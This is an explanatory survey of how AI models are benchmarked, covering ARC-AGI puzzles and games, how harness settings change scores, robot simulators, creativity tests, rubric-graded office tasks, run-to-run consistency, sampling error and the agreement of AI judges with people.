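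A milder form of selection, in how many puzzles of each type a test includes, is harder to rule out. A team that knows models struggle with tangled lines can lower models' overall scores by including more of those puzzles. Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 49.7% on BabyVision depends on the test's mix of 22 task types, because its scores on them ranged from 13% to 83%.

Selection can also raise the human score. The Sixth Sense reviewers kept a question only if they all agreed on the answer. If three quarters of the drafts were clear and people matched the reference answer on 99% of those, but on only 60% of the ambiguous rest, removing the ambiguous ones would raise the human score from 89% to 99%. Removing them is reasonable because an ambiguous question has no right answer to mark, but some of the 93.1% comes from choosing questions on which people agree. For social questions, Guo and colleagues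 accept that the scores measure agreement with the annotators' judgement, which people from another culture might not share.

### Whether human tests suit machines

Researchers disagree about how far methods for testing people apply to AI. Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, recommend psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. A psychometric score depends on how hard each question is, as well as on how many answers are right. In their example, a system that gets a question of difficulty 0.6 right and one of difficulty 0.8 wrong probably has an ability between 0.6 and 0.8. A short test with well-chosen questions can therefore be as informative as a long one.

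A standard formula for this is

*P*(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *b*))

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. If ability is two units higher, it is 88%. For tests designed for people, the difficulties come from the answers of a large sample of people.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) objects to this reliance on people's answers. It argues that a human test is calibrated for a particular population, and that using it on a language model without new validation can misrepresent what the test measures. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) similarly argues that the link between an ability and the questions meant to reveal it may hold for people but not for AI.

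A made-up test with five line comparisons and five rare objects to name shows how equal scores can then mean different things.

| Who answered | Line comparisons | Rare objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Model | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 7 of 10 |

The estimate of *θ* in the formula above depends only on the number of right answers, so the person and the model get the same ability estimate. That estimate works well for the person. Line comparisons are easy for people and rare objects are hard, so the formula predicts that someone with this score will almost certainly get the next line comparison right. It predicts the same for the model, even though the model has failed three out of five line comparisons.

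The models in the clinical study showed this reversed pattern. A person who can recognise objects from unusual angles can normally also tell which of two lines is longer, so a clinician can infer the second ability from the first. Tangtartharakul and Storrs conclude that a machine doesn't need the simple ability to have the complex one. Calling a low score a "deficit" is therefore misleading if it suggests that the model's other visual abilities must suffer too. Comparing a model with a child of a certain age can mislead in the same way, since the two may fail quite different questions.

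The results are still useful despite this objection. An engineer who wants a model to check technical drawings needs to know if it can't tell which of two lines is longer, whatever the test measures in people. But using the score to predict performance on other tasks requires validation.

Models may also share their own patterns of failure. The three models in the clinical study did poorly on largely the same tests, with correlations above 0.79 between their results. In Humanity's Sixth Sense, when at least five models failed a question, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, according to labels from Claude Opus 5. Researchers could use such patterns to estimate how hard tasks are for models, instead of relying on how hard they are for people, but they would need results from many more than three models.

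Psychometric methods would still be useful for this work, and *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* calls for new tests built and validated on established measurement principles. The two camps disagree more about reusing existing human tests, and the early record of doing so is poor. *AI Evaluation* (2014) lists a computer program's results on 12 IQ tests. The program's scores ranged from 59 to 112.5, while a person's would rarely vary that much. On eight of the tests, it scored at least 100, the usual human average.

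In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) points out that developers can study a published human test, work out for themselves how to solve its problems and write the method into a program, so that the program's score reflects the developers' intelligence. He recommends using psychometric principles to design new tests for machines, with less weight on acquired knowledge and more on the ability to learn new skills. His own attempt, ARC-AGI, is also easy for people.

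## ARC-AGI, from puzzles to interactive games (2019–2026)

ARC-AGI began in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles that Chollet published with *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The paper defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Skill alone is a poor measure, because developers can produce it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. If two players reach the same standard in an unfamiliar game, one after ten minutes of practice and the other after studying a million recorded matches, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided that neither started with relevant knowledge.

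A test of this kind needs tasks that nobody has practised and should assume only knowledge that every test-taker has. ARC-AGI assumes what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects hold together and that one thing can be inside another.

### One puzzle, step by step

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

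*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the same format as ARC. The made-up puzzle below uses the same rule as one of them.

| Grid pair | Before, from top to bottom | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Red bar (2 cells), green square (4), blue bar (3) | Green square |
| Example 2 | Blue dot (1), red square (4), yellow rectangle (6), green bar (2) | Red square, yellow rectangle |
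| Test | Green rectangle (6), blue bar (2), red square (4) | ? |

1. Group touching cells of the same colour into objects.
2. Compare the two grids in example 1. The red and blue bars disappear, so the rule might be "remove red and blue objects".
3. Check this against example 2. The red square stays and the green bar disappears, so colour isn't the reason. In both examples, the highest and lowest objects disappear.
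4. Apply the rule to the test grid. Without the green rectangle and the red square, only the blue bar is left.

A solver could also have decided to remove the two smallest objects. That rule fits both examples but wrongly leaves the green rectangle in the test.

### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed difficult for five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private test set by searching through combinations of hand-written operations (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests and a yearly competition. During the 2024 competition, the record rose from 33% to 55.5% (ARC Prize, 2024). Much of the progress came from test-time training, in which a model trains further on a puzzle's own examples before answering.

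In December 2024, Chollet and colleagues tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 76% with low effort and 88% with high effort. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. The o3 test used only 100 puzzles, so the 88% score has a margin of error of about 6.5 points.

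In March 2025, the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, which kept the grids but had puzzles that required more steps, such as applying several rules in sequence. People averaged about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, and the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified by the end of that year, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%.

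A year later, both versions were nearly saturated. ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. In the 2026 competition, four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model write thousands of them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. The foundation believes that leading models have trained on this kind of data, whether or not their developers intended it. As evidence, it points to Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received a puzzle as digits and correctly called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta", although the prompt did not mention colours. The model's training data evidently covered the format, but this doesn't show that it included the withheld puzzles.

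Beger and colleagues looked for the same problem by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". The digits are only labels for colours, so this doesn't change the puzzles themselves. In a preliminary experiment on the public puzzles, GPT-5.2 scored substantially lower on both versions when symbols replaced the digits. A solver that had learned rules about shapes and positions should lose little from the change, although symbols may be harder for a model to process in general.

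### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, replacing the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours. On each turn, it presses one of up to five keys, clicks on a cell or undoes its last move, and then sees what changed. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win.

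Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far. To avoid rewarding cultural knowledge, the designers left out letters, numbers and familiar pictures such as keys. A program detects when the player has won, so the test doesn't need the rubrics that graders use for the agent tasks in the next section.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public and deliberately easier than the 110 that are withheld. Of the withheld games, 55 are for the competition. The other 55 are "semi-private" and are used to test commercial models, whose developers could in principle record the games.

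The foundation recruited 486 members of the public in San Francisco to try candidate games. Ten people attempted each one, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished every level on their first try. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all.

### Counting actions against people's

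The score, called relative human action efficiency, depends on how many actions a model needs as well as how far it gets. For each level, let *h* be the median number of actions among the people who completed it and *a* the number the model used. Then

level score = min((*h* / *a*)², 1.15)

A level that the model doesn't finish scores 0. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15 as well, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.) The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Here is a made-up game with five levels:

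| Level (weight) | People's actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.46 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 6.46 / 15 = 43% for the game. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, here 10/15 or 67%. This limit stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very quickly. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

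Squaring penalizes wasted moves heavily. A model that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%. The foundation ends a run at five times the human count to save money. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), restarting a level counts as an action, but thinking does not. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a model needs, regardless of how much time or computation it uses.

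A score of 100% is well above what the average tester achieved. The human baseline for each level excludes testers who failed to finish it. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, and the figure may be lower on the harder withheld ones. Testers received a $5 bonus for each game they solved, but nothing extra for solving it in few moves.

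A model can score 100% without matching people on every level. If it earns the maximum of 1.15 on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, it can take almost 20% more actions than people on the fifth and still get full marks.

### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

At launch, the four models on the official leaderboard scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July 2026. Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

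OpenAI was puzzled by Sol's score, because the model had already completed much longer video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to the harness. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

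OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it used standardised settings to keep comparisons between developers fair.

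OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms that figure but also reports a score of 62.7%. ARC Prize ran both tests itself on the semi-private games. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own system to preserve private reasoning and compact long histories.

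The table shows Astra's scores in per cent at each reasoning setting, from the most effort to none.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, but the gap is almost as large (36 points) when both use maximum effort. Effort made little difference with the adapter but a great deal in the Standard harness, although Astra did better there with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible replies, which the harness lets it keep.

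The Standard score measures how well a model plays when it has to decide for itself what to write down. It is useful for comparing developers' models under identical conditions, although those conditions may suit some models better than others. The adapter score is closer to the performance a customer would get. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

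The gap between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% reflects both a better model and a different harness. In the Standard harness, the record rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September. Settings similar to those used for Astra's 99.9% had raised Sol to only 38.3%, and on easier games, so most of the remaining improvement must come from Astra itself. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore overstates the harness's role.

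With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that models would still need more actions than people even after the models could solve the games. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. The table adds newer scores, in per cent. For the three newer models, the Standard scores come from Faisal and the other scores come from ARC Prize, whose results table doesn't list the harness. Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7% presumably comes from the adapter, as the other two models' ARC Prize scores do.

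| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

ARC-AGI-3 is saturated with the adapter but not in the Standard harness, where the scores are more than 30 points apart. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first in one column and third in the other. Scores in the competition, whose winning programs can run offline, also have room to improve, as Tufa Labs won the 2026 round with 72.56%. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether models can come up with new ideas, and hopes to launch it in early 2027.

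### Harnesses built for the games

Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hints about the games, but some harnesses provide more specific help. The foundation had researchers build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the other games. On one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses can reflect their designers' ingenuity more than the model's ability to handle something new.

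For the same reason, it excludes public games from its official leaderboard. It released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying recorded human moves, to show how little a high score on them can mean.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presents a less extreme case. In their harness, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens and uses the program to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, when the record on the semi-private games was 7.8%. The method is general, but the score isn't comparable with that record because the public games are easier and, whenever Opus scored below 80% on a game, the team reran it with Fable and kept the better result.

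### Coloured grids for people, text for models

People see ARC-AGI tasks as coloured pictures, but models usually receive them as rows of numbers. The official ARC-AGI-3 runs also give the model each frame as text, so their scores are not multimodal results and don't show whether a model could play by looking at the screen. Developers can use images instead, and ARC Prize describes two prizewinning entries from 2026 that turned the frames into pictures for the model Gemma-4-31B.

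Text gives the exact colour and position of every cell, but it breaks up shapes. The cells of a vertical line, for instance, end up in separate rows of numbers.

*DiG-bench* (2026) examined how much of ARC-AGI-3's difficulty is spatial by rewriting five public games so that each state was a short string of text instead of a grid. In these versions, people no longer needed fewer steps than Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model averaged 29 steps per level (median 24) and people averaged 47 (median 23). This suggests that the spatial layout gives people an advantage, but five games are a small sample, and the new versions could not keep all of the original logic.

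ConceptARC allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can present the same puzzle as text or as an image. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten puzzles for each concept and three test grids per puzzle. An early study, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023), found that GPT-4V did substantially worse with images than GPT-4 did with text.

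Beger and colleagues repeated the comparison with three reasoning models, with and without letting them write and run Python programs. The table shows the percentage of the 480 test grids that each model got right at medium effort. The human results come from an earlier study in which people saw images.

| Who answered | Text | Text and Python | Image | Image and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
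| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 60.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 55.0 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | – | – | 73.0 | – |

o3 scored slightly higher than people when it was given the grids as text, but it got about one grid in 18 right when it was given images, as people were. The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Python helped o3 by letting it use image-processing software to read the picture. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may read the grids better.

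### Right answers from the wrong rule

Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rules they had used, then sorted those rules into three groups: those that matched the puzzle designers' idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

On the puzzle about removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. The rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. It also depended on the colour numbers, which would make no sense to someone looking at the coloured picture. On another puzzle, where the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, Claude Sonnet 4 used a rule based on how often each number appeared and got the right answer by luck.

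With text and Python, about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 27% for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify another 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers. Depending on how many of those matched the intended rule, people solved between 54% and 68% of the grids with the intended rule (0.730 × 0.74 and 0.730 × 0.93). For o3, the figure was at most 55% (0.756 × 0.73), so its small lead in accuracy shrinks or disappears.

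People might also have used number-based shortcuts if they had received the puzzles as text, but nobody has tested this. The rule a model states is also only indirect evidence of how it reached its answer, although the stated rule matched the model's output in over 90% of the cases the team checked.

When the grids were shown as images, o3 and Gemini often understood the rule but failed to reproduce the change cell by cell, so accuracy understated what they had worked out. Using Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40.0% of the grids but the correct answer for only 29.2%. Gemini gave the intended rule for 23.5% and the correct answer for 5.8%.

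Testing a model on more grids per puzzle is another way to check whether it has found a general rule. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each and gave them to open-weight models as text. The most accurate, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Slips account for some of the difference, since a model that knew every rule but made a mistake on one grid in 20 would complete only about 60% of the puzzles (0.95¹⁰). Qwen did best on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and worst on those about counting (33%).

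## Open-ended tests of action, creation and professional work (2018–2026)

ARC-AGI-3 has no answer options, but a program can still check whether the player has won. Scoring gets harder as tasks come closer to ordinary work, which people can do partly, inefficiently or well. Household simulators were an early attempt to measure those differences.

### Household tasks in a simulator

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) gives a simulated robot instructions such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker." The benchmark has 25,743 written instructions for 8,055 demonstrations in 120 rooms. A planning program, given every object's location, produced the demonstrations, which average 50 actions each. The robot sees only the view from its own camera, and to pick up an object it must mark the object's pixels in the image. Some mistakes are permanent, such as slicing the only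 apple in the kitchen when the task requires a whole one.

Task success is 1 if the room ends up exactly as the instruction requires, and 0 otherwise. Goal-condition success is the share of the required conditions that the robot meets. Putting a hot potato slice on the counter has four conditions: a potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on the counter, and the slice on the counter is the hot one. A robot that puts a cold slice on the counter meets two, so it scores 0 for task success and 50% for goal conditions.

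Both scores also have a path-weighted version, adapted from a measure that Peter Anderson and colleagues proposed for navigation in 2018. *Vision-Language Navigation* (2021) gives the formula as

weighted score = *s* × *L*\* / max(*L*\*, *L*)

where *s* is the original score, *L*\* is the length of the demonstration and *L* is the length of the robot's own attempt. If the demonstration takes 50 actions and the robot succeeds in 100, it scores 0.5. If it meets half the conditions in 80 actions, it scores 0.5 × 50/80 = 0.31. Finishing in 40 actions earns no bonus. Wasted moves cost less than in ARC-AGI-3, which squares the ratio.

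Shridhar and colleagues' own model completed less than 5% of the tasks. The test includes rooms from the training data and eight new ones. According to *One Step at a Time* (2022), the leaderboard ranks models by their success in the new rooms because models tend to memorise the familiar ones.

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted ALFRED and three other simulators into 1,128 tasks for general multimodal models. In the two household environments, EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat, the model chooses ready-made actions such as "find an apple" and the simulator handles the movements. In EB-Navigation the model moves and turns in small steps, and in EB-Manipulation it sets seven numbers that control a robot arm's position, rotation and grip.

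The table shows task success in per cent. The results for Claude 4.6 come from *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which also gave models access to more than 100 specialised programs for jobs such as locating objects and planning.

| Environment | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, no images | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.6 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 56.3 | 58.0 | 81 | 92 |
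| EB-Habitat | 59.0 | 56.0 | 67 | 77 |
| EB-Navigation | 57.7 | 17.4 | 62 | 85 |
| EB-Manipulation | 28.9 | 16.2 | 37 | 38 |

GPT-4o did as well on EB-ALFRED without images as with them. The simulator locates the apple automatically and reports in text when an action fails and why. The prompt also contains ten worked examples, and success on the basic tasks fell to around 40% without them. EB-ALFRED is therefore mostly a test of planning from text, whereas EB-Navigation clearly requires vision.

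The rise from GPT-4o to Claude 4.6 is only a rough measure of progress, because the two teams' set-ups produced different scores for the same model. When Zhou and colleagues ran GPT-4o, its scores were 8 to 12 points lower than those in the table for the first three environments and two points higher for manipulation. In navigation, their tools also raised the scores of eight models from a range of 35% to 62% to a range of 80% to 85%, so the assisted scores are little help in ranking the models.

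Models still had difficulty handling objects in late 2026, though results varied widely between tests. In *ManipScope* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 185 of 240 attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 58. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 87 of 182 manipulation tasks from 13 existing benchmarks, with success rates on individual benchmarks ranging from 0% to 100%. The model also completed only 3 of 20 ALFRED tasks, in a different set-up from EB-ALFRED. As with ARC-AGI-3, results also depend on the harness. In *Embodied First Exam* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of the robot tests in one harness and 22% in another.

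Newer robot tests still report partial credit alongside full success. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks household robots by the share of sub-goals they complete, on the grounds that this gives a smoother comparison. The choice of measure affects how far apart models appear. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), where a model watches a workbench through three cameras and operates a robot, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 41.4% to 35.7% on full success but only by 64.4 to 62.5 on partial credit. Full success matters to someone who wants the job done, but partial credit may be more useful to a developer checking whether a robot is improving.

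### Counting ideas

In the Alternative Uses Test, which the psychologist J. P. Guilford developed in the 1960s, people get a few minutes to list uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. The test has no goal state to check, so scorers count the usable answers (fluency), the different kinds of use (flexibility) and the answers that few other people gave (originality).

The table shows scores for two made-up lists of uses. The number after each use is how many people in a comparison group of 100 also thought of it. A use earns an originality point if fewer than five did.

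| List | Uses for a brick | Fluency | Flexibility | Originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wall (70), house (60), chimney (15), pizza oven (4) | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Doorstop (45), bed warmer (2), pigment for red paint (1) | 3 | 3 | 2 |

List A is longer, but all its uses are things to build. List B covers three different kinds of use.

None of the counts measures whether an idea is any good, so a brick pillow can earn a point just for being rare. Total originality also tends to rise with the length of the list, which favours a model that can easily write 500 uses. Averaging over the answers removes that advantage but rewards a person who writes down one odd idea and stops.

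The test has further problems when used on AI. Lists of uses for a brick are easy to find online, so a model may be recalling an unusual answer from its training data. The test also scores originality by how rare an answer is among people, not by how much a model's own answers vary, so a bed warmer still counts as an original idea even if the model suggests it every time. The test normally names the object in words, so it isn't multimodal unless the tester shows a picture instead.

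### Finished documents as answers

Google DeepMind's Multimodal Knowledge Agent test (MKA), launched in November 2026, covers the kind of work people do in offices, laboratories and hospitals. According to Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), it has 200 private tasks from ten industries. The model receives dense visual files, such as architectural drawings, engineering schematics or clinical scans, and has to produce a finished slide deck, spreadsheet, report or marked-up image.

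Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs the models in its own harness, Stirrup, where they can write and run code, search the web and look at images, with up to 250 turns per task. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, then checks the finished files against rubrics written by experts, which average about 70 weighted criteria per task.

The rubrics contain two kinds of criteria. "Regression" criteria are basic checks that any competent model should pass. "Climb" criteria are harder and are meant to separate strong models from one another. Only the Climb criteria count towards the headline score, the weighted satisfaction rate:

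weighted satisfaction rate = total weight of the Climb criteria met / total weight of all Climb criteria

Suppose a task asks for a fire-safety report and a marked-up floor plan based on scanned drawings of a building. A much-shortened, made-up rubric might look like this:

| Criterion | Type | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report has the requested sections | Regression | 2 | Yes |
| The plan marks all six exits | Regression | 3 | Yes |
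| The report identifies the exit that a new wall blocks | Climb | 5 | Yes |
| The report gives the longest escape route to within 1 m | Climb | 4 | No |
| The report points out that two drawings have different scales | Climb | 3 | No |
| The plan marks the blocked exit in the right place | Climb | 2 | Yes |

The model meets Climb criteria worth 7 of 14 points, so it scores 50%. If the basic checks counted, it would score 12 of 19, or 63%.

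At launch, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 57%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 54% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 53%. Fable 5.2 cost an average of $31.97 per task, about five times as much as Carbon. GPT-6.1 Sol came within ten points of the top score at $1.11 per task. Fable 5.2 led or shared the lead in five of the ten industries, while Gemini models led in science and health care. No model scored above 52% on tasks that required a Word document or a text file.

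The model could score 57% without producing a single document that meets every criterion, so the score is not the share of tasks it completed. Meeting every criterion is hard when the rubric is long. If a model met each of 70 criteria 99% of the time, and its failures were unrelated, only about half of its documents would meet all of them (0.99⁷⁰ = 0.49).

Keeping the tasks private makes contamination less likely, but it prevents outsiders from checking the rubrics for mistakes, as they did with the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. The launch announcement gives no human baseline, so it is hard to say how far 57% is from what a competent professional would score.

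### Solving a task once or every time

A model that gets a calculation right on one run and wrong on the next is of limited use for office work. Its score often doesn't show this inconsistency, because testers run each task once or average several runs.

*VIALS* (Lau, Udumulla and colleagues, 2026) contains 161 short-answer questions about images that life scientists use at work, including gels that separate proteins by size, maps of DNA rings and pictures of cells. One question asks how many outlined cells lie entirely inside the frame. GPT-5.6 Sol answered five, but the correct answer is six. Experts took an average of 16 minutes to answer each question and write a justification. The team kept only the questions whose answers the experts agreed on.

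The best models averaged 26.5% when they answered directly. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 24.4% to 65.8% when it could run code to crop, enlarge and measure the images, but it used 139 times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes).

For Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), the company ran newer models on the same questions in Stirrup, again with tools and three runs per question. There are three ways to summarise the results:

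- pass@3 is the share of tasks that the model solves at least once
- the average is the share of all runs that succeed
- pass^3 is the share of tasks that the model solves all three times

If a model gets a question right, then wrong, then right again, the question adds 1 to the first count, 2/3 to the second and nothing to the third. Artificial Analysis uses pass^3 as its headline score. Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 64%, or 103 of the 161 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra solved two fewer. These scores aren't comparable with Claude Opus 5's 65.8%, which is an average over runs, an easier measure to score well on.

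Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three-quarters of the tasks at least once, but Kimi solved only 45% of all tasks every time, compared with Astra's 63%. Of the tasks each model solved at least once, Kimi solved about 60% every time (0.45 / 0.75) and Astra about 84%.

Even Kimi's successes were far from random. If it had the same chance of success on every task, it would have to succeed in 37% of runs to solve 75% of tasks at least once (1 − 0.63³ = 0.75), and it would solve only 5% of tasks all three times (0.37³). Most tasks must therefore be ones it either nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

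More checking doesn't always produce a better answer. One question was about the approximate mass of protein spot 22 on a gel, which is 40–50 kilodaltons. GPT-6 Astra enlarged the picture once and answered correctly in six turns. Grok 4.7 took 27 turns and looked at images 20 times, drawing grids and reference lines, but answered 50–70. It had apparently measured the printed number "22" and its arrow instead of the faint spot they pointed to.

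### How much of a score is luck

The 161 questions are a sample of all the questions that Lau and colleagues could have written, and another 161 would have given somewhat different scores. If *p* is the score and *n* the number of tasks, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this difference, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

A score of 60% on 161 tasks has a standard error of √(0.60 × 0.40 / 161) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, 7.6 points either way, so the score is compatible with a true success rate of about 52% to 68% on tasks of the same kind.

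Comparing two models on the same tasks is usually more precise than this suggests, because both face the same easy and hard questions. The precision depends on how often only one of them succeeds. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra differed on 20 tasks, with Carbon winning 11 and Astra nine. This would give Carbon its actual two-task lead, but 20 coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven more often than not. The 18-point gap between Astra and Kimi is much more convincing because it is over three times the standard error of the difference (5.5 points), even ignoring the advantage of using the same tasks.

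Running the test again doesn't remove this uncertainty. With *k* runs of each task, the standard error of the average score is

√((*B* + *W*/*k*) / *n*)

where *B* is the variance that comes from some tasks being harder than others, and *W* is the variance between runs of the same task. If the average is 60%, the two add up to 0.24. Suppose *B* is 0.16 and *W* is 0.08. One run then gives a standard error of 3.9 points and three runs give 3.4. Even a thousand runs could not get it below 3.2 points, because the tasks would still be the same 161. The error bars that Lau and colleagues publish cover only the variation between runs, so they are too narrow for judging how a model would do on new questions.

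Samples in robot tests can be tiny because each attempt takes longer. *ManipScope* runs each scene five times. GPT-6 Astra put a can on a coaster in three of five attempts, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra did so in one. The 95% intervals, 23–88% and 4–62%, overlap widely, so the result does not show that the newer model is worse at this task.

MKA's top three models also score within four points of one another. If a model's scores on individual tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, its average over 200 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

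### Whether an AI judge can be trusted

A judge adds its own errors to those of sampling. To measure them, researchers have people and the judge mark the same answers and see how often they agree. As with multiple-choice scores, some of that agreement comes from chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the two marked independently. Suppose a person and a judge each pass 90 of 100 criteria. Both pass 84, both fail 4, and they disagree on 12. They agree 88% of the time, but two independent markers with the same pass rates would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. It is low because the person and the judge each fail 10 criteria, but only 4 of those are the same.

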